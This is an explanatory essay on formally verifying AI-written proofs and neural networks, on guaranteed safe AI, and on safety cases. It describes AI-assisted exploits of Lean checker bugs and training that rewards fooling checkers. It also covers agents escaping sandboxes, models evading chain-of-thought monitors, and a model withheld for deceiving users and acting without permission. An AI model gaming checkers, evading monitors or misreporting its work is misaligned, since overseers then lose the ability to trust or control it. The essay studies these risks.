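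Testing gives some idea of how much a proof with such gaps is worth. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers automatically generated C programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, for about six years of processor time. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no translation errors. These tests would be modest evidence on their own, but they are consistent with a proof that covers far more cases than anyone could run.

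### What happens when AI writes the proofs

Expert labour used to be the main cost of formal proof. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification engineer at the software company Galois describes his surprise at how well Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this work. He reports that it could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but still needed him as a "project manager".

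*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives success rates for two tasks. In the easier one, a person supplies the code and an AI proves that it meets its specification. The success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In the harder one, which Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls "vericoding", a person writes only the specification, and the AI writes both the program and the proof. AI systems succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, while the author of a Lean proof usually has to supply more of the steps.

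A success rate of 27 per cent does little harm here, though it would be alarming for a safety test. The checker rejects wrong proofs and the AI can try again, so failures use computing time but do not let bad programs through. Tegmark compares this to searching for a needle in a haystack, because the needle is hard to find but easy to recognise. He says 300 lines of Python are enough for a checker.

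In 2026, AI systems began to write proofs far longer than the one for seL4. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days in August to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human projects of this kind took much longer. Thomas Hales began a machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in January 2003 and finished in August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. He began because twelve referees had studied his original proof for four years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain.

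Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he developed with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean.

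Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be checked in Lean. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.

| Buzzard's question | How the communities checked |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it |
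| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined the exported proof |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks at MIT. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors, and the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean's own checker was still running that evening, but the next day the communities listed it among those that had checked the proof.

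On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, the smaller with about 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the smaller version and found no errors. He is also writing an explanation for human readers, which was 265 pages long and unfinished. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same report, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

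People therefore have very strong evidence for a result that they don't understand, produced by an AI system that they don't need to trust. This is close to what developers want for AI safety. But it worked because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line of Lean, and mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before the proof existed. They could check that line themselves and have machines check the other 17 million.

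Software specifications are rarely so short. The one for seL4 runs to thousands of lines, and the researchers had to work out what to put in it. Making proofs easier to produce still helps with software whose purpose people can state precisely. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists projects such as the verification of cryptographic algorithms in Microsoft's SymCrypt library and work on Cedar, a language that Amazon's cloud business uses for rules about who may access what. Tegmark's group is trying to verify the messaging app Signal. If an AI can write the proofs for such projects in days, most of the remaining human work is writing the specification and making sure it is right.

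### Exploiting flaws in the checker

A proof checker is also a program, and it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it, but the argument was invalid. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that does the final check of each proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan turned the disproof into a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers released a fix an hour after his report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

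Using several checkers is the usual protection. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This protects well against accidents, but less well against somebody who is looking for bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that nanoda didn't share the July bug. But Ramana Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit that bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

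People can also be misled by a false proof that hasn't got past the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a valid proof. The security company's staff found the flaw, which is in how Lean splits strings of text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Alpöge's proof was built for the same version, which is one reason the checks on the exported file were important. Those checks ran on a plain record of the proof that code hidden in the original files could not affect.

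AI played a part in finding both flaws. If developers train an AI system to produce proofs that a checker accepts, the training rewards a trick that fools the checker as much as it rewards a real proof. A more capable system will be better at producing both. Anyone who uses its proofs as evidence of safety therefore needs a checker that can withstand a deliberate attack, a higher standard than mathematicians used to need.

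Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Users still have to trust set theory and the computer that runs the checker. This is much safer than assuming that an AI system has good intentions, so the checker is probably the most reliable part of the method. The other parts are harder to secure when the proof is about a neural network.

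### Proving bounds on a neural network

The code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and engineers could verify it like any other program, but this would prove only that the computer multiplies and adds numbers correctly. What the network does with an input depends mostly on its parameters, which are numbers set during training rather than written by hand. Researchers who want a guarantee about the network's behaviour have to prove something about those numbers.

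Researchers who verify neural networks usually choose a set of inputs and prove that the output stays within certain limits for all of them. For an image classifier, they might prove that a picture gets the same label as a given photograph whenever the brightness of each pixel differs by at most 1 per cent. There are far too many such pictures to test one at a time, so verifiers use bound propagation, which passes the whole set through the network at once and tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take.

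A tiny network shows how it works and where it goes wrong. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that two neurons both compute ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and that the network's output is the first minus the second:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. But a verifier that stores only a range for each neuron records that each lies in [0, 1], and then takes the worst case for the subtraction:

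[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

This answer is correct, since 0 lies between −1 and 1, but the range is much too wide because the verifier doesn't keep track of the fact that the two neurons always have the same value. In a large network, this excess width can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network has a fault.

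Better verifiers keep some of the connection to the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never below x/2 and never above (x + 1)/2. Using the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2,

and swapping the lines gives y ≥ −1/2. The range is now half as wide. To get the exact answer, the verifier can split the problem in two. If x is negative, both neurons give 0. If x is positive, both give x, and x − x is 0.

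Splitting always works for networks of this kind if the verifier has enough time, but each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. With 50 such neurons, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by discarding whole groups at once, and much of the field's progress comes from finding better ways to do this.

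Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. One of its standard problems uses small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, with five inputs and 300 neurons each. The competition has also included the much larger VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A large language model can have a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. Even for the image classifier, researchers use the tools to check how it responds to slight changes in a particular picture, not to prove that it recognises every dog.

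The main problem in verifying language models is that nobody knows how to mathematically describe the set of all requests for help with a weapon, or the set of all answers that would provide it. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem. A message of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, but a verifier could handle a set that large if someone could describe it mathematically, as with the altered photographs. Without a proof, researchers can still estimate how often a rare output occurs, as Wu and Hilton did, but an estimate doesn't rule the output out.

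Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round results. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can push a network over a limit if it is already very close. A bound proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail when the network runs on a real computer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want a proof that covers an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, set out a three-part approach to this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

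An insulin pump is a simple example. Suppose the world model says that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 millimoles per litre, and that nothing else lowers it. The safety specification says that blood sugar must never fall below 4. An AI system proposes that when the level g is above 4, the pump should give a dose of

d = (g − 4)/3

units, wait for it to take full effect, and then measure again. At or below 4, it gives nothing. The verifier considers the worst case, in which each unit lowers the level by 3:

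g − 3d = g − (g − 4) = 4.

The level can't fall below 4, whatever it was at the start. The proof is about the rule, so nobody needs to know how the AI arrived at it or whether the AI had a hidden objective.

Now suppose the patient goes for a long run, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers the level by 4. If the level starts at 10, the pump gives 2 units and the level falls to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that each unit lowers the level by at most 3.

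People can make three different claims about such a pump, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Claim | What it means for the pump | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | The program always gives the dose that the rule calls for | The rule may be dangerous |
| The network obeys a bound | A neural network that chooses the dose never exceeds (g − 4)/3 units for any reading g above 4 | The sensor may report 10 when the true level is 5 |
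| The deployed system is safe | The patient's blood sugar does not fall below 4 in real use | The patient, the sensor or the user may not behave as the world model says |

Proof can settle the first two claims, given a correct checker and a computer that works as described. The third also requires evidence about patients and sensors, which has to come from observation. A simple inequality shows the difference:

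P(harm) ≤ P(the world model is wrong) + P(harm, if the world model is right).

A proof can reduce the last term to zero but doesn't change the one before it. Suppose doctors measured 1,000 patients and found none with a sensitivity above 3. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, as many as 3 in 1,000 patients could still have a higher sensitivity and fall outside the model. Even a rigorous proof then can't guarantee that a new patient's risk is below 3 in 1,000.

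The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was to use advanced AI to help people build world models and specifications for particular jobs, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. AI would then produce a controller for each job and a proof that the controller met the specification. The main safety advantage of the design is that the advanced AI would never run the grid itself.

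Such guarantees remain an aim for advanced AI. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues wrote that research on provably safe models was still needed to give AI the guarantees that are routine in other industries. They attribute this to the way developers train today's models, which produces networks whose internal logic nobody has a plan of, whereas engineers design a power station from parts they understand. ARIA's approach avoids this problem by proving properties of a simpler controller, so its success depends on how many useful jobs such a controller can do.

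### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematical proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof applies to a symbolic model, and nobody has a good enough model of the world for the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus. Predicting how a virus would affect people requires an accurate account of the human body and detailed data about actual bodies. Dickson doesn't expect more intelligent AI to remove this obstacle soon, because much of the missing information has to come from measurement. He also points out that a proof about a physical machine holds only while the machine matches its description, so somebody has to keep inspecting it.

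Yudkowsky also denies that mathematics can prove an AI safe. A claim has to be stated precisely before anyone can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis meets this requirement, but no known theorem means "this machine will not harm people".

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that a proof depends on its world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include uncertainty. The pump's designers could have allowed for any sensitivity up to 6 instead of assuming they knew each patient's exact value. The proof would then cover the runner, but doses would be smaller and treatment slower. Allowing for more possibilities makes the proof safer but limits what the system can do. This is reasonable for a pump, because doctors know roughly what can happen to a patient. It helps less with an AI system that might discover a way of affecting the world that its designers had never thought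 of, because they can't set a range for something they left out of the model.

Supporters also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations no longer fit the world model, a simple backup controller would take over. The pump could stop giving insulin as soon as the patient's blood sugar fell faster than the model allowed. This would prevent the next dose, but the last one would already be in the patient's body. A backup works if there is a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. A one-shot deployment may offer neither, so the designers would have to be right about the limits of their model before they switched the system on.

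They would also need someone to check the world model, which could be very large. AI can now produce formal text on a large scale. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can compare the Lean definitions with the original text, which people have been writing and correcting since 2005. There is no such text for the effects of a new drug or a new kind of AI agent on society. If an untrusted AI writes the model, it could leave out an effect that makes its plan dangerous, and the proof checker would still accept the proof.

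The safety specification raises a similar problem. Doctors can write down a dangerous level of blood sugar, but "harm" in general has no agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues do not need one for narrow jobs, because a specification can be deliberately strict and forbid many harmless actions along with the harmful ones. But for a general assistant that gives advice, writes programs and talks to people about their lives, a specification strict enough to exclude all harm would probably forbid most of what the assistant is meant to do.

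Tegmark's reply avoids part of the problem. He thinks developers should use their most powerful networks to discover methods and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs, rather than assume that the networks themselves will be deployed. If Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, he says, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

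This is the most practical of the replies, because people have long experience of writing specifications for programs with narrow jobs. How far it can go depends on Tegmark's conjecture that the share of knowledge that can be turned into code keeps growing with intelligence. He points out that cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into code, and he expects that a superintelligence could export much of what it knows. He offers no measurement of this. One reason for doubt is that people are excellent at recognising faces, yet nobody has managed to write down how they do it as a short program with a specification. Companies would also have to give up the general-purpose agents that they are now selling.

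A verified program can still be dangerous. Wentworth's fusion generator could be proved to produce cheap power safely, and its plans could still help someone build a bomb. A deceptive AI could also exploit anything the specification leaves open. If a specification covers the results a program must return but not the messages it may send, the AI could add code that leaks the user's data and still supply a valid proof. People who write specifications for an untrusted author have to list what the program must not do as carefully as what it must do.

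### Verifying the systems around a model

Touzet and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else, and the researchers want AI developers to do the same. As long as neural networks remain opaque, the firm guarantees will have to come mainly from the ordinary software around them.

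People can specify what much of that software should do. An operating-system kernel controls whether a program can reach another program's memory. An access system like Cedar determines whether an agent may open a file, and a cryptographic library protects the keys. A developer could require proofs for all the components between a model and the outside world, and have several independent checkers examine the proofs. The proven claim would be something like "no program in this environment can send data except through this one channel". As long as the assumptions about the hardware and everything else hold, the claim is true however intelligent the model is, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

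Proof is better suited to test environments, such as those that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, than to the agents themselves. But the developer would have to verify both the individual components and how they fit together. One wrong setting could leave a second channel open, and the settings would be easy to omit from the specification.

The assumptions also need more care when the program inside is a capable AI. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as its manual says and that the caches are handled correctly, which people check by hand. Attackers have already found ways to read secrets through a processor's caches and to change data in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A system better than people at finding such flaws would look for them in the processor and the cache handling, which the proof assumes are correct.

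A model is useful only if somebody reads its answers, runs its programs or acts on its advice, so even perfect isolation has to leave a deliberate channel for its output. A verified environment can limit how many answers leave and where they go, and it can keep a record that the model can't alter. It can't determine whether a convincing answer is true or whether the reader should follow its advice.

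## Safety cases: combining incomplete evidence into a decision

A clean test record, an activation probe and a verified sandbox each support a narrow claim about a model. Somebody still has to decide whether to keep training the model, let staff use it or release it. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so others can check it.

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In British nuclear power, for example, the operator writes the case and a regulator judges it. Anthropic has published sketches of what a safety case for AI might look like, and warns that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Ideally, it would like a case to end with an upper limit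 on the probability of catastrophe.

### A short safety case for one claim

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. A good one also records the doubts that remain. Before writing it, engineers have to decide what the claim is about. Long (2026) describes how they do this in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on his training with safety engineers at the University of York. The engineers draw a boundary between the parts they are responsible for and the environment, then list the conditions in which they expect people to use the system.

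Suppose a company wants its programmers to write code with a new model. The boundary contains the model, its sandbox, the monitors and the staff who respond to alarms. The conditions are programming work on the company's own machines for three months. The main claim is that, during those months, the model will not cause serious harm by covertly working against the company.

The company can divide this into smaller claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed in November 2026 to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. These claims fit this example well. Subversion means working covertly against the developers' intentions. The evidence and doubts are illustrations.

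| Claim | Possible evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A review of the training tasks and their scoring | Reviewers may have missed a task that rewarded cheating |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Thousands of trials, some designed to provoke it | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in earlier use | Logs from a smaller group of programmers | Those programmers may have given it few opportunities |
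| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials with models trained to commit sabotage | The model may not write its reasoning down |

The argument has to show why these claims together support the main one. For example, it might be that training gave the model no reason to subvert the company, and that neither testing nor use has shown any sign that it would, so an attempt is unlikely. If the model tried anyway, the monitors would catch it in time for staff to step in.

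Writing the argument out exposes two problems. First, none of the four claims covers "in time". A monitor that detects the reasoning an hour after the damage would still satisfy the last claim, so the company needs a further claim about how quickly its staff can stop the model. Second, the claim about earlier use depends on the claim about monitors, since finding no attempts in the logs means little unless the monitors would have detected one. A doubt about the monitors therefore weakens two of the four claims.

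Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. The company either answers it with evidence or leaves it open in the case, where the decision-makers will see it. To answer the doubt about unwritten reasoning, for instance, the company could hide its trained saboteurs' reasoning from the monitors and check whether the monitors still catch the saboteurs from their actions. If the monitors don't, the defeater stays in the case.

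Long thinks that engineers who apply this method to highly capable AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. The example illustrates one difficulty. Engineers' safety arguments usually cover harm from a system's intended use and leave out attacks on it. But if the model has a hidden objective, the attacker is part of the system, and an attack may happen while the programmers are using the model exactly as the company intended.

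### Four kinds of argument

Much of the vocabulary for AI safety cases comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), which distinguishes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that they could not cause one given the measures around them, such as sandboxes and monitors. A trustworthiness argument is that the systems behave well even though they could do substantial harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers' assertion that the systems are safe.

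*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early cases to rest on inability because the other kinds of argument lack well-established methods. An inability argument is also the easiest to check, since testers can try as hard as they like to make the model do the dangerous thing. But it stops holding once a model succeeds, so developers will need the later kinds as AI becomes more powerful. The programming example already combines two of these, using control for the claim about monitors and trustworthiness for the other three claims.

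Trustworthiness arguments depend on showing that an AI system does not have something, such as a hidden objective, and neither tests nor inspection tools yet provide strong evidence of this. Deference arguments raise the same difficulty about the AI adviser, because a developer needs some reason to believe the adviser and can't get that reason by asking it. Clymer and colleagues consider advisers that are truthful and advisers that merely have an incentive to be, but people must first establish either one by other means.

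### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

Two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

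The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that staff and AI agents should check the training data for flaws that reward cheating, and that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block progress. Red teams (people or models that play the attacker) should attack the sandbox using versions of the model from the training run itself. Records of the agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter.

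Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, staff must begin pausing every run it affects.

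Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. He would also record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model strategically gives up. This is sensible, because even when the safeguard works, the attempt is evidence of a problem with the model, which a company would miss if it recorded only damage.

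The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company handles a model from training to release, with a safety review before each new stage.

- During research, the model has no live internet access. OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring because it can't yet rely fully on the model's alignment, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
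- During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so more depends on alignment and on controls that stop data leaking out.
- During external deployment, customers use the model, and OpenAI again depends more on alignment and system-level controls than it does in research.

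OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before broader use inside the company. In the November account, OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions and that a committee of the board may oversee them. A chief scientist who doubts a training run can stop it. The advisory group can only advise against a release, because under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* it recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

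Anthropic publishes its own assessments in risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The post also lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. On Calvin's account, a report that failed to convince its reviewers would not oblige Anthropic to stop.

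### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. As with inspection tools, this works best if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

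or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 2 per cent of attempts hit a weakness that all three safeguards share. All of these succeed, and the others get through at the same rate as before:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

The failure rate is now 2.1 per cent, about 21 times as high. More safeguards with the same weakness hardly reduce it.

| Number of safeguards | Attempts that get past all of them, if they fail independently | With a 2% common cause |
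|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With three safeguards in place, halving the common cause would lower the rate to 1.1 per cent, a larger reduction than the company would get from adding a fourth safeguard.

AI safeguards can easily share a weakness. If three monitors all read the chain of thought, a model that writes nothing down may get past all of them, and monitors built from the same model may overlook the same things. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitors that use different kinds of information. Probes look for patterns in the model's activations, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript. This should make a shared failure less likely. But if the later layers examined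 only what the probes had flagged, they would remove false alarms without catching anything the probes missed, so the three layers together would miss at least as many attempts as the probes alone.

OpenAI has some evidence that its layers of safeguards can fail separately. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet because DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, was misconfigured. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It has also built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

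The company also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had originally broken in. This supports the missing claim in the programming example, that staff could act in time. But OpenAI expanded the monitors after the incident, so the replay tested them on an attack the company already knew about. A faster attack might also leave less than half an hour.

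Red teams could discover a common cause that produces complete failure in 2 per cent of attempts, but they would need millions of varied attempts to rule out one that does so once in a million. The 2 per cent figure also assumes that attempts hit the shared weakness by chance, whereas a model that knew about the weakness could use it every time.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg studied a related problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. When experts conclude that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, that figure holds only if their argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a poor model of the situation or a mistake in the calculation. The full probability of harm is

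P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case they would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. Then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

The risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the company collects enough evidence to lower that figure to one in a billion, the total stays at about one in 10,000. If it instead lowers the chance of a flaw in its argument to one in a thousand, the total falls to about one in 90,000. Past a certain point, a company reduces the risk more by checking its argument than by adding evidence to it.

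There is no record of how often AI safety cases turn out to be wrong, and 1 per cent seems optimistic for such a new method. The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is just as uncertain. It need not be high, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. METR could find fault with Anthropic's methodology and still agree that the risk was low. If the argument for a far more capable model failed, reviewers would have less reason to be confident that the risk was low.

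### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for this reason. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had finished it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that they had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

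The authors had relied on a good operating record instead of searching for hazards. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model whose predecessors caused no disaster, and would have much less than thirty years of experience to rely on.

The usual responses are to have an independent challenger look for what is wrong with the case and to keep a written list of defeaters, which makes it harder for the authors to forget an awkward doubt. By the formula, if a challenger finds 80 per cent of serious flaws and the authors repair them, the chance that one remains falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and the total risk falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 48,000. But if the challenger shares the assumption that misled the authors, the risk doesn't fall at all.

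OpenAI's dissents apply this idea, but the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. The outside assessors who began work in November are more independent. Their scrutiny matters most for doubts that nobody inside has thought of, because a complete list of known defeaters can still leave out the one that causes the accident.

A challenger also needs to know that the evidence concerns the right model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that a company tested the same system it released, or that the published record of the test is complete. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes a remedy in three steps:

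1. The company publishes a hash of each released version, which is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.
2. It runs its safety tests on secure hardware that keeps a complete and unalterable record.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance, so that people can later check the hash and the record.

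These steps would stop a company from testing one model and releasing another. They would not reveal whether it had chosen good tests.

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that independent review will be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expects this to lead to a kind of "safetywashing", in which companies continue to act dangerously, but with a stamp of approval. He also warns that companies would have less reason to run their models on tasks where the models might misbehave, because the results could block a deployment. Confirmation bias would then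 affect which evidence gets produced as well as how people interpret it.

The lack of a good method would lead to refusals rather than approvals if a company had to stop whenever its reviewers were unconvinced. Westover himself lists pausing for too long among his lesser objections. His main prediction depends on who has to convince whom, and on whether the reviewers can refuse in practice. His argument is stronger against claims about a model's hidden aims than against claims about a sandbox or the speed of a shutdown, which people already know how to test. A safety case for deployment can also leave out risks that don't depend on deployment. For example, thieves could steal a company's models or methods and use them dangerously.

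### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model.

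OpenAI therefore stopped the release because of evidence collected beforehand, without waiting for an accident among customers. The company was under strong commercial pressure, so its decision counts against the view that such tests never change a decision. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a recent model to sell. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that customers would love and only its safety staff distrusted.

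Tests could also find these faults. A model that deceived its testers more skilfully would have scored better, and OpenAI might have released it. OpenAI made the decision after it had trained the model and run it internally, which would have been too late if the danger had arisen during training. The new guidelines were not the reason for the decision, since they cover training runs and OpenAI published them on the day the newspaper reported the decision.

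Training another model from the same base also gives a faulty one another chance to pass. Suppose that every candidate inherits a serious fault from the base model, and that the tests miss it 10 per cent of the time, independently for each candidate. The chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which is 41 per cent for five candidates and 65 per cent for ten. A company that keeps retraining until a model passes should therefore report the failed candidates in the safety case for the one it releases, along with its reasons for thinking that the last round of training removed the fault and did not merely hide it.

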